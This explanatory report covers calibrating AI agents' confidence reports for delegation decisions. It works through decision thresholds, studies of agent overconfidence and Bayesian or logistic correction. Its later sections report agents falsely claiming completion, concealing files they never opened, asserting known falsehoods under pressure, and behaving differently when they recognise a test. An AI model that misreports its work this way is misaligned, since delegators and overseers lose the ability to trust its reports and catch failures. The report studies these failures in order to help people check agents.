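# How far to trust an AI agent's stated confidence when delegating work

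## What is an agent's confidence report, and which decisions rest on it?

An AI agent is a program, today nearly always built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It plans, runs commands or searches, and uses the results to decide what to do next. People use agents to write software, draft briefs and review documents, and they seldom watch every step. Much of what they know about the work comes from the agent itself, which may state how likely it is to succeed or say that it has finished. A confidence report is any such statement, in numbers or words. The Delegator is the person who decides whether the agent does the task and whether anyone checks the result.

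Suppose a login service starts rejecting valid passwords. An engineer describes the fault to a coding agent, which says it has a 90% chance of fixing it. She can fix the fault herself, test the agent's patch before shipping it, or ship the patch untested. The best choice depends on how often the agent actually succeeds when it says 90%, and on how bad a failure would be.

### Kinds of report

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, open with almost the same fault. Before any code existed, the estimate was 72%. Midway through the work it was 78%, and for the finished patch it was 92%. The patch failed. (In their set-up a separate agent built on the same model supplies the estimate, so the model is judging work of its own kind.)

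The timing of an estimate matters because the available information and the pending decision both change as the work proceeds. Before the work began, the study's estimating agent could read the task and the code but could not run or change anything, so it based its estimate on how hard the task looked. An estimate at this stage matters for deciding whether to delegate the task. Estimates made partway through, taken in the study at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, matter for deciding whether to stop the run or intervene. An estimate made afterwards matters for deciding whether to accept the work as it stands, and delegators rely on it most when they have no independent test of the result.

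Reports also differ in form. A number is the easiest to use. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used one prompt to have the agent end with a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the work was correct. Everyday reports are less precise. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real sessions between developers and coding agents. In one session, the agent tested a rebuilt plugin only against a stand-in for the real service, then assured the user that it "should start normally". The plugin hung when the user tried it. In another session, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

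A bare "done" contains no number, but a Delegator who accepts the work because of it has treated it as close to 100% confidence. The word also combines two claims, that the agent carried out the steps and that the result works. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested only the first claim. They had twelve models review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full, and compared the agent's final account with the log of what it had opened. In 67.9% of runs the agent had not opened every file, and in 80.4% of those runs the account either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Yang and colleagues counted false or unsupported claims of both kinds and found at least one in 37.24% of 435 work reports. Users notice some of these misreports. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a classification of failures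 that users had described, 10.3% of the descriptions concerned actions that the agent had misreported.

### Why a task of many steps is different

Much research on confidence in language models concerns single answers, such as naming the capital of France. For an agent, Kaddour and colleagues define the corresponding quantity as the probability that a whole sequence of file edits, commands and test runs ends in success. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that we can't simply infer this probability from confidence in single answers, because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes ten steps without error about 90% of the time, fifty steps 61% of the time and a hundred steps 37% of the time.

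Multiplying the confidence stated at each step doesn't generally give the right confidence for the whole task either, because real steps depend on one another. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task that depends on one toss of a fair coin. The task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in both cases, so a report of 50% per step is right, but the product of 25% is wrong in both.

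Some of the uncertainty comes from outside the model. A search may return a stale page, or a tool may accept a wrong argument and return a plausible result. The agent can then build on the mistake for many steps before anything exposes it. Existing methods still tend to take confidence only from the agent's final action, according to *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026). Confidence stated at each step may be no more reliable. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), step-by-step confidence predicted the outcome of the whole episode with close to chance accuracy until the researchers trained the agent on those outcomes.

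### Base rate, calibration and discrimination

One failed patch cannot refute a stated confidence of 90%, so judging an agent's reports takes results from many tasks. The starting point is the base rate, the share of comparable tasks on which the agent succeeds, regardless of its stated confidence. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that tasks it rates at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. It is overconfident if its average stated confidence exceeds its success rate, and the difference is the amount of overconfidence. Discrimination, a separate property, is how well the reports distinguish tasks that succeed from tasks that fail. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) calls this metacognitive sensitivity, a term from psychology.

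An agent can have either property without the other. Take two agents that each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on 60.

| | Stated on the 60 successes | Stated on the 40 failures | Overconfidence | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Agent B | 99% | 90% | 35 points | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Agent A always states its base rate, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for picking out the 40 failures. Agent B is badly miscalibrated, yet anyone who knows its record can tell that 99% means success and 90% means failure.

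The last three columns show the measures that studies of confidence usually use. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, taken over groups of reports with similar stated confidence. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better.

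The Brier score penalises poor calibration as well as rewarding separation, and here it ranks A above B, although B would be more useful to someone who could correct for its bias. Calibration error depends on how the analyst groups the reports. Putting all reports of 90% or more in a single group would give B a calibration error of 0.35. Discrimination depends partly on skill at the task, as Servajean and Servajean stress, so an agent with a higher AUROC than another is not necessarily the better judge of its own work.

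### Do it, check it or trust it

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists the chance of success among the features of a task that bear on delegation, along with cost, duration and how hard the result is to verify. A small model with invented numbers shows how most of these combine. A finished task is worth 100. The Delegator can do it for 50 and always succeeds. The agent costs 10 and succeeds with probability *p*. A check costs another 10 and finds every failure, and the Delegator then redoes the failed task for 50.

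- Doing it oneself yields 100 − 50 = 50.
- Delegating without a check yields 100*p* − 10.
- Delegating with a check yields 100 − 10 − 10 − 50(1 − *p*), which is 80 − 50(1 − *p*).

Doing the task oneself and delegating it with a check are equally good at *p* = 0.4, and delegating with and without a check are equally good at *p* = 0.8. So the Delegator should do the task when *p* is below 0.4, delegate and check when it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and delegate without checking when it is above 0.8.

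The lower threshold is the combined cost of the agent and the check divided by the cost of doing the task, or 20/50. The upper threshold depends on the chance of failure, 1 − *p*. A check is no longer worthwhile when that chance falls below the cost of the check divided by what it saves when it catches a failure, or 10/50. The saving is 50 because a missed failure costs 100, while a caught one costs only the 50 for redoing the task.

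The delegation threshold is the value of *p* above which delegating a task beats doing it oneself. It is 0.4 if a check is available and 0.6 if not. For these numbers, the formula in *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) also gives 0.6. In that paper, a user either completes a task worth *r* at effort *e* or pays a fee *c* to delegate it, and should delegate when the chance of success exceeds 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

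A check that takes a fifth as long as the work is not far from what Patwardhan and colleagues measured. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do one of their tasks and 109 minutes to review an agent's attempt. Leaving aside the few minutes the model takes, the lower threshold would be 109/404, about 0.27. They estimated time savings by the same arithmetic, assuming that an expert reviews the agent's attempt and redoes the task if necessary. GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred to the human expert's 12.5% of the time, made the process slower than unaided work; o4-mini, at 29.1%, roughly broke even; and GPT-5, at 39.0%, made it 1.12 times as fast. Those models are now old, and an attempt can be usable without being better than an expert's.

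The engineer's best choice depends on how often the agent's reports of 90% come true. If they come true nine times in ten, she should ship the patch untested. At seven times in ten she should test it, and at three in ten she should write it herself. Once the agent has done the work, its 10 is already spent, so the threshold for testing falls to *p* = 0.2. From there upwards, testing the patch beats throwing it away and starting afresh. The threshold for shipping untested stays at 0.8.

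Agent A always reports 60%, so under the same rule the Delegator always delegates and checks, and averages 60 a task. Agent B reports either 90% or 99%, both above 0.8, so a Delegator who takes B at its word never checks and averages 50, which is no better than doing everything by hand. A Delegator who knows B's record leaves B the 60 tasks it will complete, does the other 40 personally, and averages 74.

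### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that checks are perfect, that failures do no lasting harm, and that the Delegator bears the whole loss. If any of these assumptions is false, the thresholds change.

| Change to the example | Do it oneself below | Delegate unchecked above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The check finds 80% of failures | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The check finds half of failures or fewer | 0.60 | 0.60 |
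| A missed failure does a further 100 of harm | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| The further 100 of harm occurs before any check | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The Delegator values success at 70, not 100 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A weaker check is worth running over a narrower range of *p*, with the range shrinking from both ends. It becomes better to do more of the doubtful tasks by hand and, less obviously, to delegate more of the promising ones unchecked, because the check is no longer worth running on them. Once the check misses half of all failures, it isn't worth running at any value of *p*.

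Harm from failure usually raises the upper threshold. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which a defect takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to repair, but ten hours to undo if it is missed. Checking then saves time on average until the agent's error rate falls below about 0.85%, a success rate of more than 99%. Patwardhan and colleagues left catastrophic mistakes out of their savings estimates, although experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

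Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong recipient. When a mistake is irreversible, checking afterwards can still get the task done correctly but can't undo the harm. In the example, the middle range then disappears, and the Delegator should do the task personally unless *p* exceeds 0.8. The Delegator cannot tell these cases apart from the confidence report alone, since an agent may report 75% whether a mistake would be reversible or irreversible.

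The decision to check also depends on who bears the loss. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse the same three choices for a worker who weighs their own gains and losses while an employer bears other losses. A worker who values success at 70 stops checking once *p* reaches 0.5, but an employer who values it at 100 would want checks until *p* reaches 0.8, even though neither has misjudged the agent. Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour changes abruptly at the boundaries between the choices. A small error in *p* near a threshold can therefore change what a person does, while a much larger error elsewhere may have no effect.

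Real checks also vary in length. In Lijo's model, the worker searches longer when a defect seems more likely. If searches average five minutes and errors are common enough to justify checking even at the mistaken rate, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed defects are counted. A worker who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses about 7 minutes. An inflated confidence report would therefore do more damage than an equally deflated one. Lijo tested the mechanism on an AI reviewer, not on people, by having it check briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. When the instructions gave a tenth of the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate, and the share of briefs with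 an uncaught wrong figure was 22.5% instead of zero.

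## How well do agents' reports predict whether they succeed?

The engineer with the broken login service needs to know how often an agent succeeds when it reports a 90% chance of success. In most tests, agents succeeded far less often than they predicted, and their reports distinguished successes from failures only slightly better than chance. The most detailed evidence comes from coding agents built on older models, and only some of the results have held up on newer ones.

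### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that on average require changes to 107 lines across four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. The agents estimating success could not run code at any stage, so they could not see the test results.

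| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC three-quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
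| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After the agents finished the work, their average estimate of success was between two and three and a half times their actual success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, estimated 73% but succeeded 35% of the time. With the costs in the login example, a Delegator who believed the estimate would delegate the task and check the result, but at the actual rate she would do better to write the fix herself. The agents' errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

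The estimates barely ranked successes above failures, which makes the overconfidence matter more. For estimates made after the work, the highest AUROC was 0.58, little better than chance. The samples were small, with only 22 successes for Gemini. The 95% interval around GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so its estimates might be worthless or moderately useful.

For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures better than those made afterwards, even though the estimating agent had less information. The differences were small and none was statistically significant, so the pattern is only suggestive. Kaddour and colleagues think that a plausible patch distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it could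 not confirm the setting's exact name without an outside reference. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Estimates fell over the course of the work in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude's. Such a fall gives a Delegator little reason to intervene, because confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's even fell slightly more in the successful runs, by 46 points against 38. Between the halfway and three-quarter marks, Claude's average estimate dropped from 37% to 17%, passing its true success rate of 27%. At that moment Claude would have looked well calibrated on average, although its estimates were close to useless for telling which runs would succeed. Only Gemini's estimates got better at this during the work, with their AUROC rising from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64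 at the halfway mark and staying there.

Asking several models doesn't make the predictions reliable. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Taking the higher of the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex gave before and after the work raised its AUROC to 0.68, but also raised its overconfidence to 44 points.

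### Asking for bugs

The ordinary prompt told the reviewing agent to examine the patch and estimate the probability that it was correct. A second version told it to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps first. One patch that failed was a single-line change adding a new identifier to a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function left the new field out of its output, and gave the patch 25%.

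Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their average estimate by 12 to 15 points and cut the share of failed patches rated at 70% or more from 72% to 45%. Kaddour and colleagues think this is because reviewers ordinarily note what looks right and rarely try to prove a patch wrong, whereas the instruction makes them look for evidence against it.

Lower estimates can be more accurate overall without being any better at distinguishing good patches from bad ones, though. When an agent succeeds on only a quarter or a third of its tasks, almost any general reduction brings its estimates closer to the truth. So Kaddour and colleagues compared the reduction on failed patches with the reduction on successful ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the search for bugs lowered estimates by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones, so it did not help the model tell them apart. A statistical correction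 of the model's ordinary estimates produced better calibration than the search did. The reductions were 18 and 5 points for Gemini, and 16 and 8 for Claude, which suggests that the search helped these models identify bad patches, although neither difference was statistically significant.

A bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one. The difference is small compared with the cost of an engineer's time, so the bug-finding prompt is worth trying even on this evidence. With that prompt, the three models were still overconfident by 20 to 40 points.

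### Whether experience improves the estimates

Kaddour and colleagues had one agent judge another's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) instead asked agents about their own work. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software problems, and estimated their chance of success after every tool call (each command or search).

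Most models' estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, though the researchers had expected them to. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail after finishing than at the first step. The Sonnet models improved at this early on and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and the difference shrank. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

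Confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other. The prompts may partly explain the difference, because Kaddour and colleagues told an outside agent to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked agents about their own progress. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause is unclear. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long tasks, average confidence was 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, but only 31% of runs succeeded. Confidence early in a run predicted failure only weakly. A Delegator therefore has little reason to rely on an agent's mid-run confidence when deciding whether to stop the run.

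Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine short programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. The model could decline any contract, and it saw the result of each one it accepted. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

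By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many and roughly broke even. Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious overall, but no better at telling which contracts it could complete. Its stated chance of success also fell much less than its acceptance rate. Even after repeated failures, every model predicted success more than half the time.

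The models' reported confidence matched how they acted, since their choices made sense given their own estimates and some aversion to risk. They lost money because the estimates were too high. But showing an agent its past failures may only lead it to turn down more work, without making its reports more useful for choosing between tasks. The contracts were also much shorter than most delegated work, and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning so that the models could not solve a problem before estimating their chance of success.

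### How much an agent could know

The tasks themselves may partly explain why agents' confidence does a poor job of separating successes from failures. According to *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), when an agent attempts a SWE-bench Verified task once, failure usually produces no visible sign and is hard to foresee. Results also vary between attempts. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long programming tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four tries. An estimate based only on the task description could not predict which attempts at the same task would succeed.

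Models do better on short judgements. Servajean and Servajean had GPT-5 and two other models classify sentences, for example as positive or negative, and rate their confidence in each answer. They compared each model's ratings with those of an ideal observer working from the same information. All fell short of the ideal, but some came close. This suggests that an inability to express doubt doesn't fully explain why models' confidence is poor at separating successes from failures on long tasks.

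However, an agent can avoid overconfidence even when it is hard to predict which tasks it will complete. Like Agent A in the earlier example, GPT-5.2-Codex would have been perfectly calibrated if it had stated its overall success rate, 35%, as its confidence on every task.

### People judging their own performance

People are overconfident too, but they seem better at adjusting their confidence after a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 experiment by the psychologist Trent Cash and three colleagues, who asked people and four chatbots to answer trivia questions, predict football results and Academy Award winners, and identify hand-drawn sketches. Both groups estimated their scores before and after the task, and both tended to be overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people moved their estimates towards their real scores. In Cash's example, someone expects 18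 correct answers, gets 15, and then guesses 16. The chatbots didn't adjust like this and, if anything, grew more overconfident.

Google's Gemini gave the most extreme result. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14. ChatGPT-4 identified an average of 12.5, about as many as the human participants.

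People were better at correcting their estimates of their overall score, which is different from knowing which answers were right. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an earlier presentation of the research, reported only the football predictions. ChatGPT was well calibrated and people were slightly underconfident. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, people and chatbots all scored between 0.05 and 0.24, with no significant difference between them.

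These tasks are very different from a long coding job. Barkan and colleagues didn't include a human comparison for their tasks because it would have cost too much, so these studies don't show whether a programmer would predict success on long coding jobs better than an agent does.

### Search results and running code

Unlike chatbots answering trivia, agents use tools, and the type of tool appears to matter. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. The researchers tested three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model: one without tools, one with instructions for using a tool, and one with additional training in using it. They measured average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong.

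| Questions | Tool | Confidence without the tool | With instructions | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (factual) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often crashes or returns an error, but a search nearly always returns something. The model can then mistake a page that repeats the words of the question for evidence that its answer is right.

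The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the question, because all the search questions were factual and all the code questions were mathematical. Confidence in wrong mathematical answers also started at 97%, which left little room for it to rise. The fall was modest in practical terms, since even the trained model with a code interpreter was 87% confident in its wrong answers on AIME 2024, where it solved only 18% of the problems.

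Xuan and colleagues then tried to train search agents to report confidence more accurately. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn the highest reward. One established reward gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence as a fraction. An answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so a model can avoid losses by answering badly and reporting zero confidence. Under this reward, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's calibration error was only 0.09, but its accuracy on Natural Questions was 22%, compared with 43% after ordinary search training.

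Their own reward prevents this by always scoring a correct answer above a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²), which is at least 1, and a wrong one earns −*β*₂*q*², which is never more than 0. Both *β*₁ and *β*₂ are positive weights. With this reward, the same model answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. Its calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.53 after ordinary search training, and its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.60. Lowering every report by the same amount would not change the AUROC, so the training must have improved how the model ranked its answers.

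Calibration also improved on a set of questions absent from the training, where the error fell from 0.61 to 0.19, and on live web search. In a similar experiment with the code interpreter, training also reduced calibration error, but the error stayed above 0.5 on the hardest mathematics problems. All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading agents, and gave short answers that a program could mark. The study shows that training can improve confidence reports, but it did not test this for an agent working on a large codebase.

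### What has held up on newer models

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked more recent agents to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, then estimate their score, from 0 to 100, on a hidden set of tests. This is an estimate of how much of the work is right, which differs from the probability that all of it is. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average and gave high estimates even for failed work. In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, with some estimates in the mid-90s for programs that passed fewer than half the tests.

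Claude Opus 5 was an exception because it usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 for two programs that had scored 99.5% and 96.7%. The task may explain much of this, since Opus 5's programs passed 96.8% of the tests on average, which left little room to overrate them. When both models failed badly at rebuilding the PHP programming language, scoring 7% and 14.5%, each guessed about 70. An agent whose estimates vary too little will seem underconfident on easy work and overconfident on hard work.

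*Blind Spots* (2026) found that estimates made before the work also responded weakly to difficulty. The models read a description of a command-line task and predicted their chance of success. On the easier of two benchmarks, overconfidence ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2, a large open model, to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, every model lowered its predictions, but by less than its success rate fell. A model's overconfidence on one kind of work therefore can't be assumed to be the same on another.

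This also means that a newer agent can look better calibrated on an old benchmark just because it solves more of the tasks. People tend to give better agents harder work, and the agents still often fail at it. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest of nine recent models and completed 18.5% of its attempts. The test didn't include confidence reports, but at that success rate, an average stated confidence of 40% would be more than 20 points too high.

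Several newer models are also overconfident, though Opus 5 is a partial exception. There is also some evidence that agents' confidence does little to distinguish their successes from their failures, since the scores that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave themselves had little correlation with their results. The evidence for the other findings is weaker. Kaddour and colleagues tested the apparent advantage of asking for confidence before the work, and the effects of bug-finding prompts, on only three models, all since superseded. Barkan and colleagues tested learning from failure on models no newer than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the comparison of tools used only one small Qwen model.

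### False reports of completion

Agents also often say they have finished a task when they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), by Laksh Advani, checked such claims in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps whose database records what the agent changed. Among agents that stated explicitly whether they had finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% depending on the model, and was higher on easier tasks, where agents often claimed success after barely exploring. AI judges that read the transcripts tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of completion, so a second AI is a poor check if it relies on the first one's account. Comparing claims with outcomes also misses some false reports, because an agent can complete a task and still misdescribe what it did, as Yang and colleagues note.

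Newer models make false claims as well. The twelve models that Smyth and colleagues tested on file reviews included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. When models left files unopened, they concealed the gap in 59% (Opus 5) to 96% (GPT-5.6-luna) of their reviews. More capable models were no more candid. Telling agents to divide the work among subagents made complete reviews more common, but at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

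Agents' claims of complete coverage were unreliable in tests by Smyth and colleagues. Agents opened every file in 366 of 1,140 reviews and falsely claimed to have read everything in another 409. Even if they had also claimed full coverage in all 366, fewer than half of the claims would have been true. Agents missed 58% of the planted defects when they falsely claimed full coverage, compared with 32% when they opened every file. They missed 77% when they admitted to partial coverage, so those admissions were a good reason to check the work further. The researchers had designed the reviews to be demanding, and easier work might produce fewer false claims.

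Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes it as less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. It also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when the harm seems low. For the earlier Fable 5, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) relays Anthropic's test result that 4.6% of the model's coding summaries were dishonest, against 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Smyth and colleagues' reviews, however, Fable 5 concealed unread files in 40 of 100 runs. The two tests involve different work, and they suggest that a low rate of dishonesty in one kind of report doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

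Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's audit of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that in 43% of the transcripts the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes behaviour. Without that information, a Delegator cannot tell whether false claims will be more or less common in ordinary work than in the developer's tests.

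## How should a stated confidence be turned into a probability of success?

Discounting means replacing an agent's stated confidence with a probability of success estimated from its record. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) defines the corrected figure, for any forecaster, as the probability of the outcome given the forecast. With a long record, the engineer could correct a stated 90% by calculating how often the agent succeeded on past tasks when it said 90%.

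An agent's stated confidence has to be corrected before it is used to decide whether to accept the agent's work. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that a rule with two thresholds, one for rejecting work outright and one for accepting it unchecked, is optimal when the score is calibrated, but most agents' raw reports are not calibrated.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

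Few Delegators have seen enough reports of exactly 90% to estimate the probability of success by counting how many of those tasks succeeded. Bayes' rule gives the same probability from the base rate, how often the agent gives such a report when it succeeds, and how often it does so when it fails. The calculation is simplest in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A base rate of 35% means odds of 35/65, or 0.54.

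Odds after the report = base-rate odds × (share of successes with the report ÷ share of failures with the report)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose two agents, C and D, each succeed on 35% of tasks and state a confidence of "90% or more" on 60% of their successes. Agent C also states it on 50% of its failures, while Agent D does so on only 15%.

| | Likelihood ratio of "90% or more" | Chance of success after it | Chance of success after a lower report |
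|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 60/50 = 1.2 | 39% | 30% |
| Agent D | 60/15 = 4 | 68% | 20% |

Counting tasks gives the same answers. Of 200 tasks, Agent C succeeds on 70 and fails on 130. It says "90% or more" on 42 of the successes and 65 of the failures, so it succeeds on 42 of the 107 tasks where it reports high confidence, or 39%.

With the costs in the login example, the engineer should write the fix herself below 40%, test the agent's patch between 40% and 80%, and ship it untested above 80%. At face value, a report of 90% tells her to ship, for an expected gain of 80. She would actually average 29 with Agent C and 58 with Agent D. She does better to test Agent D's patch, which averages 64, and to write the fix herself rather than use Agent C, which yields 50. (Agent C's 39% is so close to the threshold that testing its patch would be almost as good.)

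Agent C's lower reports also lead her to write the fix herself, so its reports never change what she does. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies the same reasoning to tuberculosis, advising doctors to test only when the result could move the probability of disease across a treatment threshold. For an agent with a 35% base rate, delegating with a check beats doing the work only if the report is at least 1.24 times as common among successes as among failures. Shipping untested requires a ratio of 7.4.

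### Why subtracting a fixed amount fails

GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate for finished patches was 38 points too high. Subtracting 38 points from every report would correct that average but leave most individual figures wrong. A report of 90% would become 52% whichever agent gave it, although the right reduction is about 51 points for Agent C and 22 for Agent D. A report of 30% would become −8%, which is not a possible probability.

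Subtracting a fixed amount also keeps reports of 60% and 90% 30 points apart, even if the agent succeeds equally often after both. The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by nearly the same amount on good and bad patches, much as a fixed subtraction would, and the model's calibration error fell only from 0.42 to 0.30.

### Logistic recalibration

A better correction works on the odds and has two adjustable numbers. Statisticians call it logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling after the computer scientist John Platt. If *q* is the stated confidence and *p* the corrected probability, then

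logit(*p*) = *a* + *b* logit(*q*)

where logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *x*/(1 − *x*). In terms of odds, the formula raises the stated odds to the power *b* and multiplies the result by e^*a*. Take *a* = −1.2 and *b* = 0.5. The correction is then the square root of the stated odds, times 0.30.

| Stated confidence | Stated odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability | Reduction |
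|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.37 | 27% | 33 points |
| 90% | 9 | 0.90 | 47% | 43 points |
| 99% | 99 | 3.0 | 75% | 24 points |

The engineer should write the fix herself after a report of 60%, and test the patch after a report of 90% or 99%. She can also convert her thresholds to stated confidences once, instead of correcting every report. For this agent, a corrected probability of 40% corresponds to a stated confidence of 83%, and 80% corresponds to 99.4%.

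The intercept *a* sets the general level and equals the corrected log-odds for a report of 50%, which here becomes 23%. The slope *b* scales the differences between reports, measured in log-odds. At *b* = 1 those differences are unchanged, and if *a* = 0 as well, the reports need no correction. A slope below 1 means that the reports are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. If *b* is negative, higher confidence goes with more failures. *VLAConf* (2026), which corrects success estimates for robots using a small set of trial runs, does not allow a slope that reverses the order of the estimates.

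"Overconfidence" sometimes means any slope below 1, which is different from stated confidence being too high on average. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) uses the term this way, with a "calibration coefficient" that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1982. If an agent has *b* = 1 and a negative *a*, the differences between its reports are the right size in log-odds, but all its reports are too high.

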